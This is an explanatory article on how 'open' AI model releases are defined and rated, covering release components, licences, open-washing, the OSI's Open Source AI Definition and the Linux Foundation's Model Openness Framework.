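# Degrees of openness in AI models, and open-washing in safety and transparency ratings

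## What a model release contains, and what "open" can mean

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which people outside a developer can obtain the parts of an AI model and use them as they like. The term comes from open-source software, where its meaning has been fairly settled since the late 1990s, but it has no settled meaning in AI. Some developers keep a model on their own servers and let people use it only through a website or a paid connection. Others post it for anyone to download, most often on the website Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of models there at more than two million. Many arrangements fall between these two approaches, and developers have called a good number of them "open" or "open source".

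These arrangements differ in which components (parts of the model that can be released separately) the developer shares and what the licence lets recipients do with them.

### The components, in the order of their making

A language model is first trained on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. A recipient of this *training data* can check it for bias or abusive material and use it to train another model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages in which researchers have documented hate speech. Later stages of training use smaller datasets, such as ranked answers from which the model learns what people prefer. A recipient can use these to see how the developer shaped the model's style and its handling of unsafe requests.

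The *data-processing code* removes duplicates, filters out poor text and splits the rest into the units a model processes. Recipients can use it to check how the developer cleaned the data. The *training code* contains the training procedure and its settings. Anyone with enough computing power can use it to repeat the training or run it on other data. *Intermediate checkpoints* are copies of the model that the developer saves at intervals during training. Researchers can use them to follow how a model's abilities develop. EleutherAI, a research collective, published 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models in its Pythia series.

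Training ends with the *final weights*, the learned numbers that combine with the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) to produce its outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, inspect or compress the weights, and change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new examples). A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever else the developer withholds.

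*Inference code* runs the weights and lets a recipient get the same performance from the model as the developer did. *Evaluation code* lets outsiders rerun the developer's tests, and *evaluation results* let them compare the model with others. The evaluation code matters because, as Basdevant and colleagues point out, spacing, punctuation and capital letters in a test question can shift a model's score.

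The remaining components are documents, which *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) defines. A *model card* describes a model's intended uses, test results and risks, so that readers can judge whether it suits their purpose. A *data card* summarises what a dataset contains and how its makers collected it, which helps readers spot likely biases without seeing the data itself. A *technical report* explains the model's performance and use in more detail, though not necessarily enough for anyone to rebuild it.

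### Why the software test does not carry over

Software has a workable test of openness. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into the instructions that a machine runs. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source licences, keeps the reference text, *The Open Source Definition*. It requires a release to include the source code in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying the program. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)*, the OSI's edition with commentary, excludes intermediate forms such as the output of a translator. The test works because programmers edit the source code and the program is made from it, so anyone who has it can change the program and see why it behaves as it does.

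In a model, different components do these two jobs. People who want to change a model usually fine-tune its weights and leave the original data alone, which makes the weights look like source code. But Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) observe in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* that code and data generate the weights. In that respect, weights look more like the compiled program that the software definition excludes. They are billions of numbers that do not show which texts went into them or what the developer filtered out. Fine-tuning also cannot undo everything. If some of the training text turns out to be fraudulent, or its owner withdraws consent, Basdevant and colleagues see no simple way to remove it from the weights except retraining the whole model.

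What should count as "source" depends on what it is for. The weights are enough for someone who mainly wants to adapt a model, but someone who wants to study it or check the developer's account will also want the data, or at least a good description of it. The objection to requiring the data is practical. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that privacy, licensing and consent complicate its full release. The OSI addresses the question for AI with its Open Source AI Definition, a single pass-or-fail test.

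### What the licence allows

An open-source licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, study, modify and share a work for any purpose. Some developers write custom licences with use restrictions, which limit who may use a model or for what purpose. Many models have no stated licence.

One research project can involve most of these kinds of licence. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of how language models represent truth internally, lists the terms of every model in its experiments. Mistral-7B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 are under Apache 2.0, but a smaller Qwen2.5 model is licensed for non-commercial use only. Llama 3.1 has Meta's own licence, which includes an acceptable-use policy. The code for Google's Gemma 2 is under Apache 2.0, but the weights, which are what most people download, are under Google's terms, which prohibit certain uses. Calling Gemma 2 "Apache-licensed"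 would therefore be accurate only for its code.

Some use restrictions have a safety purpose. The OpenRAIL family of licences forbids certain harmful uses but otherwise keeps much of the freedom of open source. White and colleagues call models under such licences "source-available", a term borrowed from software, rather than open. They also doubt that open-source licences fit weights, because lawyers wrote those licences for code and weights are data. They say no court has tested this, and they recommend open-data licences instead.

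Longpre and colleagues found that, among the most popular models on Hugging Face, models with licences for open use accounted for 55.1% of downloads in 2025. Models whose licences had an acceptable-use policy accounted for 9.7%, and models with no documented licence for 31.2%. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, counted items instead of downloads and found a similar share, with no declared licence for 35.4% of nearly 17,000 programs, models and datasets. Among the models, individuals omitted a licence more often than companies did. Where copyright applies, the owner keeps the right to copy and modify unless a licence grants it to others, so a cautious company may be able to do less with an unlicensed model than with a restricted one.

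Stated licences are not always reliable either. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports 765 different licence labels on Hugging Face and GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and 495 of those labels matched no recognised licence. White and colleagues describe developers who fine-tune a restricted model and publish the result under Apache 2.0, which the original terms do not permit. Wang and colleagues found at least one licence conflict in 52% of the supply chains they traced from program to model to dataset, though their count is broad and includes missing licences and even MIT-licensed programs that depend on Apache 2.0 models.

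### Degrees of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Nobody outside the company can use a fully closed system, such as DeepMind's language model Gopher. The next level is staged release, as when OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. After that come hosted access through an application, as with the image generator Midjourney; access through an API, which lets other people's software connect to the model, as with GPT-3; and downloadable weights. The fully open level includes EleutherAI's GPT-J and the BigScience community's BLOOM, whose makers released every component. Greater openness makes outside audits and research easier but misuse harder to control.

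Staged release differs from the other options in this series because it describes the timing of a release, not the access people end up with. GPT-2, which was released in stages, eventually became downloadable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, lists seven options and omits staged release. It divides API access into two options and separates full releases with use restrictions from those without. The table follows the report's list, except that the example in the last row, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, is taken from Smith and colleagues.

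| Level of access | What users can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular application | Midjourney v7 |
| API access to the model | Send it requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt it to their own needs | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Weights available for download | Run it on their own computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
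| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Run the model and its code within the licence's limits | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, data and code, without use restrictions | Use, modify and share all of it | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |

A single scale from closed to open cannot fully describe BLOOM. Solaiman places it at the fully open end because its makers released everything. Bengio and colleagues place it one step lower because its OpenRAIL licence restricts use, and White and colleagues do not count it as open for the same reason. They agree on the facts but give different weight to the number of components released and the freedom of the licence, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Mistral-7B has the opposite combination from BLOOM, with an Apache 2.0 licence on its weights but no training data released, and it is hard to see what would make either model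 simply "more open" than the other.

A recipient may be unable to use what a developer has released. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Beyond Release* that running the largest Llama 3.1 model takes at least eight high-end Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. A small model derived from DeepSeek R1, however, runs on a personal computer.

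### Openness, transparency and safety

Openness is how many components outsiders can obtain and how freely they may use them. Transparency is how much a developer discloses about a model and about its own conduct, whether or not it releases any components. A safety rating is an outside score or grade of how well a developer assesses and reduces the harm its models could do. A developer can rank high on one of these and low on another.

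Many models on Hugging Face are open but not transparent. Up to 2022, 79.3% of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' sample of popular models went to models with disclosed and publicly available training data. In 2025 the share was 39.8%, and another 43.1% went to models whose developers said nothing about their data. (For a model adapted from another, these figures cover only the data used in the adaptation.) Conversely, a closed model can be transparent if its developer publishes a detailed system card, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A system card is a long document on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Its readers cannot download the model, but they may learn more about how the developer tested it than someone who has another model's weights and a thin model card.

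Openness and safety affect each other, but neither determines the other. Once weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, and Bengio and colleagues find that malicious users can remove their safeguards far more easily than those of a closed model. Public weights also let more outsiders look for flaws. Much depends on what the developer did before release. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned versions of them as an attacker might, and these did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Closed models can be misused too. Solaiman and colleagues recount that people used early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard to write malicious code. Basdevant and colleagues add that safety depends on the whole system in use. The operator of a closed product can put filters and monitoring around the model, whereas anyone who downloads weights decides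 alone whether to add them.

A model can just as easily be transparent but unsafe, or the reverse. A developer who publishes a training dataset containing hate speech is being transparent, but the model has still learned from that speech. Gopher was the opposite case, because outsiders could neither examine nor misuse it.

### Open-washing

Open-washing, a term modelled on "greenwashing", means calling a release "open" or "open source" when its components or licence do not support the claim. Smith and colleagues stress the motive. They say companies market systems as open in order to influence policymakers, regulators and consumers, while withholding the components that outsiders would need to scrutinise or reuse them. White and colleagues attribute part of the mislabelling to confusion, because many developers do not realise that open-source licences cover code and fit the rest of a model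 poorly. A wrong label misleads readers in either case, so the definition does not depend on the developer's intention. A prominent example is Meta's Llama, which was called open source although its release was restricted.

A release can only be called open-washing against a standard it fails to meet, and Paris and colleagues observe that the lack of an agreed meaning for "open" makes instances harder to identify. Even specialists classify the same release differently. Bengio and colleagues describe gpt-oss as open-weight, while Smith and colleagues call it "partially open", a category they place below open-weight. A developer can therefore defend calling many kinds of release "open". "Open source" is a riskier claim because in software the term already rules out use restrictions.

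## The Open Source AI Definition: a single pass-or-fail test

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) sets the minimum an AI system must meet for the Open Source Initiative (OSI) to consider it open source. The OSI published version 1.0 on 28 October 2024, after more than two years of podcasts, workshops and public drafts. The OSI's introductory page, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, lists combating open-washing and informing regulators among the reasons for having a definition. According to the OSI's record of the process, it first planned to finish in 2025. The board moved the deadline to October 2024 after partners objected that by 2025 the phrase "open source AI" might have lost any clear meaning, or EU regulators might have defined it without them.

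### What a developer must release

The Open Source Initiative's definition requires the terms of an open-source AI system to give everyone four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works and inspect its components, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it, modified or not, for any purpose.

A legal right to modify a model is worth little to someone who lacks the parts needed to do it. The OSAID therefore keeps the software definition's demand for the "preferred form" for making modifications, which for a machine-learning system has three elements:

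- *Data information*: enough detail about the training data "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".
- *Code*: the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under OSI-approved licences.
- *Parameters*: the weights and other configuration settings, under OSI-approved terms. Intermediate checkpoints are only an example of what a developer might include.

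Data information has three compulsory parts. The first is a complete description of all the training data, including data the developer cannot share. It must explain where the data came from, its scope and characteristics, and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered it. The second is a list of all the publicly available training data and where to find it. The third is a list of all the training data that others can get from third parties, including for a fee, and where to get it. Suppose a company trains a medical model on public web pages, a publisher's archive that others can license, and hospital records it cannot share. It would have to describe all three collections and list where to get the web pages and the archive, but it would not have to release the hospital records.

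The same requirements apply whether a developer releases a whole system, a model or only weights. "Open Source weights" must come with the data information and code used to produce them, so an Apache 2.0 licence on a weights file is not enough on its own. The OSAID uses "terms" for parameters and "licences" only for code, because the legal status of weights is unsettled.

The Open Source Initiative's checklist, which draws its components from the Model Openness Framework (MOF), does not require model cards, evaluation code or evaluation results, all of which matter to a safety rater. A developer could therefore pass without publishing any safety tests. The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the definition does not guide or enforce responsible development, which it treats as a separate discussion. A pass is evidence of openness and of transparency about data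 and training, but not of safety.

### Why the definition stops short of the data

The OSI's first reason is practical. In early 2024 it asked four groups of volunteers to vote on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share an AI system. Each group studied one system: BLOOM, Llama 2, Pythia or the computer-vision library OpenCV. The volunteers rated training code, inference code, architecture and parameters "required", the top rating. They rated data-processing code "likely required" and training datasets "maybe required", along with usage documentation and the research paper.

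The OSI then drew the line just above the datasets, a placement it calls arbitrary. It says it wanted to test whether a definition that didn't require data would include Pythia, whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States, and still exclude Llama, Phi and Grok. Because the OSI chose the line partly to get these results, they are not independent evidence that the line is in the right place.

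The second reason is legal. The OSI distinguishes four classes of training data. Developers may freely reshare *open* data. Others can inspect *public* data while it stays online and can acquire *obtainable* data, possibly for a fee. *Unshareable* data, such as patients' records, must stay private, so the OSI wants it described in enough detail that, for example, another hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

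The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) adds that patients may consent to the use of their data in training but not to its publication. EU copyright law lets developers train on some protected works without letting them redistribute those works. National rules also differ, and the report cites Italy's state copyright on the statue of David. Any large dataset will contain some copyrighted material by accident, and the OSI does not think a model should lose its open-source status if such material is found.

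### The validation exercise

Between May and July 2024 volunteers tried the draft definition on systems whose developers described them as open. The OSI published these results:

| Result | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
| Would probably pass with different licence terms | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (Technology Innovation Institute) |
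| Failed, for missing components, incompatible terms or both | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (X), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

The evidence behind the table is thin. The OSI lists 13 systems under review and reports that most volunteers could not finish because they could not find the documentation they needed. Three of the 13 (Arctic, OpenCV and Viking) have no published result, and StarCoder2 has a result but is not on the list. Three of Pythia's four reviewers worked for EleutherAI, and LLM360 certified its own models.

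The reviewers also worked from drafts with looser wording on data. In the Open Source Initiative's version 0.0.8, the details about provenance, selection and labelling were examples of what a developer might disclose, and the skilled person could rebuild the system with "the same or similar data". Version 1.0 made the details compulsory. The change probably makes no difference to OLMo, because its makers published the data itself. But they did more than describe the data, so its pass is not evidence of whether a description alone would ever be enough. According to the checklist, a reviewer without the datasets has to "extrapolate" from the papers and data cards.

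The OSI calls the results part of the process of writing the definition and "not certifications of any kind". It says it will review legal documents but not individual AI systems, just as it approves software licences but not software. A rater therefore has no official register in which to look up a model. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), from a British industry body for open technology, cites the five passes as a sign of how narrow validation has been. But the five passes come from one unfinished exercise in 2024, and nobody has counted how many systems would pass now.

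### The dispute over training data

Within days of the release, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that training data is the source code of a neural network, because the data programs the network. He wrote that a definition that lets developers keep this data secret "makes no sense". In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) wrote for the Software Freedom Conservancy that software freedom advocates had feared this moment for decades.

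The OSI replies that nobody programs a language model the way people program the Linux kernel. The model acquires its behaviour in training, often unpredictably, and even its creators struggle to repeat the process exactly. That is true, but if no component of a model matches source code exactly, the word "source" can only apply by analogy, and the question remains which component comes closest. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), a broadly favourable analysis, accepts that data and source code are not equivalent but still concludes that the datasets come closest.

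The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has the better case on modifying a model but not on studying one, because the two require different components. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) illustrates the value of open-source AI with an experiment on OLMo, in which researchers added new information to the training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. They needed the full dataset and the intermediate checkpoints. The OSAID requires neither, so a system could pass and still not support the study that the OSI uses as its example.

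Critics also say that a system nobody can rebuild is not open source. The OSI points out that its software definition made exact reproducibility possible but never required it. But a programmer with the source code can build the program from the same material, while a hospital that follows another hospital's data description trains its model on different patients' records. The model may be useful, but the hospital cannot use it to find out whether the first hospital mislabelled its records. The OSAID also doesn't specify how to measure whether two systems are "substantially equivalent", such as by comparing their test scores or their errors.

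Some defenders of the definition compared private training data to the proprietary system libraries that open-source programs sometimes run on. A contributor to the OSI forum thread *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* rejected the comparison, arguing that anyone can run the text editor Emacs on Apple's proprietary operating system and verify what Emacs does, whereas training data shapes a model's output from within. This argument is convincing about verifying a model, but less so about adapting one.

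A third criticism is that the definition is vague about data. In the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* (2024), Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, Radboud University researchers who assess the openness of models, warned that a definition that is vague about datasets would be ineffective and would invite open-washing. They wrote this before the text was final, and version 1.0 addresses part of their complaint. In *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025), Benhamou and Reymond, legal scholars at the University of Geneva, call its disclosure duty "rather expansive". They note that the duty has no exception for trade secrets and is stricter than the EU AI Act's requirement to summarize training content.

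Developers would be most likely to exploit the remaining gap, which is between the definition's wording and the OSI's explanation of it. In its FAQ, the OSI says that developers must share open data, and it counts "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form. The definition itself contains no such rule. It mentions "unshareable data" without defining the term, and it does not require a developer to show that sharing is impossible. A company that owns a dataset outright but prefers to keep it private might therefore meet the definition as worded by describing the data thoroughly, even though it would fail under the OSI's explanation. The G7's labels for open AI make a narrower exception for data.

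The OSI's strongest argument for leaving the data out is that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a "tiny" niche. A contributor to another forum thread, *Training data access*, argued that few if any models would qualify apart from toy examples and research models of limited use, because nobody could train a capable language model from scratch on freely licensed material alone. The OSI's own 2025 report weakens that claim, since the small niche does include serious models. The report welcomes the Common Pile, an open dataset from EleutherAI, and describes OLMo as a project whose models train entirely on open datasets.

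The legal obstacles are a stronger argument against making developers republish their data than against requiring them to train on data that others can also get. A participant in the thread *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* proposed a compromise close to the second rule, which would require the training datasets but accept publicly accessible data even where its licence is not open. That would admit many models trained on web pages, though the OSI points out the risk that pages disappear and links break.

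It would not admit the medical model. The two sides disagree about what the label is for. The OSI wants open-source AI to exist in medicine, so it fits the definition to what medical developers can lawfully release. A critic can accept every fact about patient privacy and still reply that such a model may be valuable and as open as the law allows without being open source. Open Future would have preferred a different name for systems that meet the OSAID, with "open source" kept for those whose data is also open. But Open Future goes too far when it equates the OSAID's level of openness with what many observers call open weights, because Llama 2 and Mixtral both have downloadable weights and failed to meet the OSAID.

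The dispute has continued for two years since the release. RedMonk's *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* (2026), an industry analyst firm's report on the Linux Foundation's conference, found no consensus on data licences, or even on which organisation should decide on them. An OSAID pass does not show whether the data is available, so a rater who wants to know whether outsiders can check a developer's account of its data should record availability separately.

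### What a pass-or-fail result gives a rater

The OSI deliberately chose a binary test. Stefano Maffulli, its executive director at the time of the 2025 report, described open source as a "binary gate threshold". Linux and the BSD operating systems, for example, both qualify despite having very different licences. Lawmakers who write exemptions for open-source AI need a binary test because a developer either gets an exemption or does not.

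Because the OSAID is pass-or-fail, a developer cannot make up for a restrictive licence with a long technical report and some sample code, as it could on a points scale. A model whose licence forbids some uses fails whatever else the developer releases. The test has also had some effect on how companies defend the label. Open Future notes that Meta, which called its Llama models open source, publicly disagreed with the definition, and takes this as a sign of pressure. That pressure is only reputational because, as OpenUK points out, the OSI has no trade mark on "open source" and cannot stop anyone from using the term.

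Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warn that a single definition is a "single pressure point", because a company that gets one clause softened changes the verdict on every model the clause affects. They prefer a composite score, in which lobbying over one component would shift only part of the result. Schneier suspected that industry had already co-opted the OSI. There is some evidence for this, but not much. Two Meta employees were in the group that studied Llama 2 and were also among its reviewers, but Llama 2 still failed. The data clause suits companies that want to keep their datasets private, but it still requires them to disclose far more than Meta had disclosed about Llama.

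The larger problem for a rating is that very different releases get the same fail. BLOOM, a full release, failed only because of its use restrictions, but a bare weights file with no code and no account of its data also fails. A rater who turned these verdicts into scores would give both a zero, although outsiders can examine BLOOM thoroughly and the weights file hardly at all. BLOOM's fail is especially awkward for a safety rating because its use restrictions were meant to prevent harm.

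A pass also hides differences between systems. OLMo, released with its full dataset, would get the same result as a system whose developer had only described its data. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, complained in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say* that the definition took a "one size fits all" approach where a spectrum was needed. Benhamou and Reymond call it "take it or leave it", expect only some projects to comply, and suggest that several tiers might work better. The MOF has such tiers, and the OSI's checklist describes the OSAID as a threshold across them.

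Raters can use the two approaches together. The OSAID is well suited to the narrow job of deciding whether a developer's claim to be "open source" is true by the OSI's standard. A rater who uses it for that should also record whether a system failed because of its licence, its code or its data information, since the verdict alone doesn't distinguish BLOOM from a weights file.

### Adoption and review up to late 2026

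Support for the definition has grown slowly. The OSI's list at launch named 21 organisations, including Mozilla, SUSE, Bloomberg and EleutherAI. By July 2026 OpenUK counted 25, along with 170 individuals, and concluded that the OSAID "did not gain support". It observed that AI developers were largely absent and that many endorsers had helped to write the text. OpenUK is not neutral, since it partnered with Meta on the launch of Llama 2, but its count is easy to check. The launch list included none of the largest AI companies, and the developers on it, such as EleutherAI and LLM360, already released most of what the OSAID requires.

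Meanwhile a competing label, "open weights", has gained ground. OpenUK reports that a group called the Open Weights Alliance presented an Open Weights Definition in Paris in 2025. The definition guarantees only the freedoms to use and to share. The OSI complained that year that many people still said "open source AI" when they meant only open weights. In August 2026 the OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* noted that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla report had OSI-approved licences, but that this did not mean they met the OSAID. Developers have evidently found it easier to adopt OSI-approved licences than to disclose what the OSAID requires.

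The OSI has expected to revise the definition from the start. Its 2024 plan had a committee suggesting changes every quarter. According to the Linux news site LWN, Pamela Chestek of the OSI told an audience that nobody disagreed about the principles and that the implementation was "the piece of it that we know is going to change". A year after the release, a session at the All Things Open conference, *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), was due to include an update on recommendations to the OSI's board for steps toward a new version.

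In autumn 2026 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) invited people from universities, industry, government and civil society to a series of small meetings about the definition's impact, practical use and future (*Open Source AI Salons*, 2026). It scheduled the first for Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October and another for Barcelona on 27 October. On 10 November the OSI confirmed that the Raleigh meeting had taken place. Its website still offered version 1.0 of the definition as the current text.

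The salons are less public than the process that produced that text. In 2024 the volunteers voted under their initials on a public spreadsheet, so anyone could see who thought the training data was unnecessary. The salons follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. This may help company staff speak frankly, and some companies had complained that the first process moved too fast for them to agree on an official position. It will also make it harder for outsiders to tell whose arguments shaped any change to the data clause.

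## The Model Openness Framework: 17 components in three classes

The Model Openness Framework (MOF) places a model release in one of three classes, or in none, according to which components the developer has published and under what licences. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, published the framework in March 2024, seven months before the OSAID. White and colleagues set out the full rules in their October 2024 revision. Their later version, for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, keeps the three classes and adds a new licence, OpenMDW.

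### Completeness and openness

People call a component "open" because of its licence, because anyone can obtain it, or because it is thorough enough to be useful. White and colleagues think this has made the word too vague, so they use two terms. *Completeness* is the availability of the components from a model's whole development. *Openness* depends only on a component's licence, which must let anyone use, study, modify and share the component. This is narrower than the usual sense of openness, which also covers how much a developer releases.

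The split does not measure how thorough each component is. In *MOT*, Le Hors (2026), who co-authored the original paper, defines completeness more ambitiously, as information thorough enough to make each component usable without further context. But the class table in the same slides is still a checklist of components and has no test of their thoroughness.

Class III is the lowest class and Class I the highest. To reach a class, a developer must publish every component required for that class and those below it.

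| Class | Component | Type | Accepted licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Model architecture | Code | OSI-approved |
| III | Final weights | Data | Open data licence preferred, OSI-approved accepted |
| III | Technical report or research paper | Document | Open content licence |
| III | Evaluation results | Document | Open content licence |
| III | Model card | Document | Open content licence |
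| III | Data card | Document | Open content licence |
| III | Sample model outputs (optional) | Data or code | None needed |
| II, Open Tooling | Training, validation and testing code | Code | OSI-approved |
| II | Inference code | Code | OSI-approved |
| II | Evaluation code | Code | OSI-approved |
| II | Evaluation data | Data | Open data or content licence |
| II | Supporting libraries and tools (optional) | Code | OSI-approved |
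| I, Open Science | Research paper | Document | Open content licence |
| I | Training datasets | Data | Any licence, or none |
| I | Data-processing code | Code | OSI-approved |
| I | Intermediate checkpoints | Data | Open data licence preferred, OSI-approved accepted |
| I | Model metadata (optional) | Data | Open data licence |

The number of components depends on how people count them. The table has 17 because it separates the final weights from the intermediate checkpoints. White and colleagues' own list of accepted licences has 16 because it treats all weights as one component. Le Hors also counts the weights once, but reaches 17 by adding a configuration file that every release must contain. Basdevant and colleagues, describing the March 2024 version, counted 17 items but only 15 components from the model's development. The October 2024 class table does not mark supporting libraries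 as optional, although the description beside it does. Le Hors's 2026 table resolves the inconsistency by marking them as optional.

According to Le Hors, a Class III release lets outsiders build a product on the model or fine-tune it. Class II lets them follow the training process and check the developer's benchmark claims. Class I lets them audit the model from end to end and reproduce a similar one. The OSAID's requirements don't match any one class, since they include the data-processing code from Class I but not the evaluation code from Class II.

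### Matching the licence to the component

Every required component except the training datasets must have an open licence. White and colleagues also recommend a licence written for the type of component: a software licence such as Apache 2.0 for code, a data licence such as the Linux Foundation's CDLA-Permissive-2.0 for weights, and a Creative Commons licence for documents.

White and colleagues make this recommendation because they doubt that licences written for code suit weights. Most permissive software licences do not mention data, so in their scenario a developer could wait until many people have adopted a model and then demand royalties, claiming that the licence never covered the weights. The MOF still accepts MIT or Apache 2.0 for weights, so ignoring the recommendation does not lower a model's class. The rule for code is stricter and requires an OSI-approved licence.

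White and colleagues contradict themselves about whether training data needs an open licence. They allow any licence in their definition of the datasets component and accept unlicensed data in their licence table, but in discussing the framework's limits they write that data must have an open licence. Le Hors also applies the open-licence rule to every component. The lenient version has more support in the detailed rules and makes Class I far easier to reach for models trained on copyrighted web text. Under that version, outsiders may be able to inspect the data behind a Class I model but not have the right to reuse it.

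### OpenMDW: one licence for everything

A developer who follows all the recommendations needs three or more licences, plus a configuration file, MOF.JSON, which lists each component with its location and licence. Dolan (2026) reports in *For Approval* that academic researchers who wanted to adopt the MOF found this confusing and asked for one licence that would cover a whole release. The Linux Foundation responded with OpenMDW, short for "Open Model, Data and Weights", which Dolan, a senior vice-president at the foundation, was submitting to the OSI for approval.

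OpenMDW, a licence the Linux Foundation introduced in 2025, covers copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights. Recipients may do as they like with the materials, but anyone who passes them on must keep the licence text and the notices of origin. The licence places no conditions on what people do with the model's outputs. A single licence file at the top of the release is enough, which removes most of the work of recording which licence covers what.

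OpenMDW simplifies licensing but does not make a release more complete. *Simplifying AI Model Licensing with OpenMDW* (Caldeira, 2025) explains that the licence covers whatever the developer includes and requires no particular component. A developer can therefore apply OpenMDW to a bare weights file that would not reach even Class III. Because the same foundation publishes the licence and the framework, a reader could easily take the licence as a sign that a release meets the framework's requirements.

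The Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 of the licence on 28 May. The same day, NVIDIA announced that it would use the licence for future releases in four model families. Under version 1.0, recipients lost their rights if they sued someone for patent infringement over the materials. Version 1.1 extends this to copyright suits, with an exception for people who were sued first.

The OSI's reviewers questioned this clause in August 2026. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, pointed out that the licence never defines a "release". He worried that someone who brought a copyright claim over one model could also lose the right to use documentation for other models. Dolan replied that each set of materials comes under its own agreement, so a claim over one set does not affect another. Sado (2026), in *For Approval*, found most of Dolan's answers persuasive but was still concerned about a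 different clause, which makes recipients "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights. Sado thought a court might read that clause as a condition of the licence and proposed an extra sentence to rule this out.

The OSI's decision matters for the MOF because the October 2024 rules accept only OSI-approved licences for code. Read literally, they excluded code under OpenMDW when Dolan applied, even though Caldeira presents the licence as a replacement for the whole mixture of licences. Any new licence also carries legal risk. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Fontana says that unfamiliar terms, restrictions and unclear drafting add risk that a real open-source licence does not have. OpenMDW has no use restrictions, but it is unfamiliar, and the reviewers were debating what parts of it meant.

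Adoption of the licence is still small. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), published on the licence's own website, counted 48 groups of models from 12 groups of publishers by the end of August. Dolan names NVIDIA, Arcee AI, ByteDance and IBM among the users.

### Classifying OLMo and DeepSeek-R1

In the classification process White and colleagues describe, the developer lists everything released, matches each item to a component and checks its licence. The release then belongs to the highest class whose required components are all present under accepted licences.

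OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a release with data and code:

1. *Class III.* The weights and architecture are available without use restrictions. The institute's papers and model cards report test results and describe the training data. These documents need not be separate files, because the MOF lets a developer put the evaluation results in a paper or a model card, for example.
2. *Class II.* The institute also publishes its training, inference and evaluation code. It may leave out standard benchmark data that is already in wide circulation, as long as it identifies the tests and their versions.
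3. *Class I.* The training data, the code that processed it and the intermediate checkpoints are public too, along with a research paper.

OLMo therefore belongs in Class I, the highest class, provided that its documents, code and weights all have open licences. However, OLMo is a family of models and a class applies to one release, so a later version without its intermediate checkpoints would drop to Class II.

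DeepSeek-R1 is a release of weights under a permissive licence:

1. *Class III.* The weights have an MIT licence, which the MOF accepts although it would prefer a data licence. DeepSeek also published the architecture, a model card and a paper with test results. The doubtful item is the data card. White and colleagues observe that the reports and model cards of many open models contain little about where the training data came from or how the developer treated it. If DeepSeek's documents describe the data well enough to serve as a data card, and have open licences themselves, R1 is in Class III. If not, it has no class.
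2. *Class II.* R1 cannot rise this far without its training code, which DeepSeek has not released. The class also requires the evaluation code.
3. *Class I.* The training datasets are missing as well. Publishing them alone would not raise R1's class, because Class I includes everything in Class II.

A missing data card or missing evaluation results therefore bar a release even from Class III. The same rule produces some odd results when a single item is missing from an otherwise complete release:

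| Missing item | Resulting class |
|---|---|
| Sample model outputs | I |
| Training datasets | II |
| Evaluation code | III |
| Data card | None |
| Evaluation results | None |

A developer who publishes the whole training dataset but omits the data card gets no class, even though outsiders could write a data card from the dataset but could not recreate the dataset from a data card. Withholding the dataset lowers the release by only one class.

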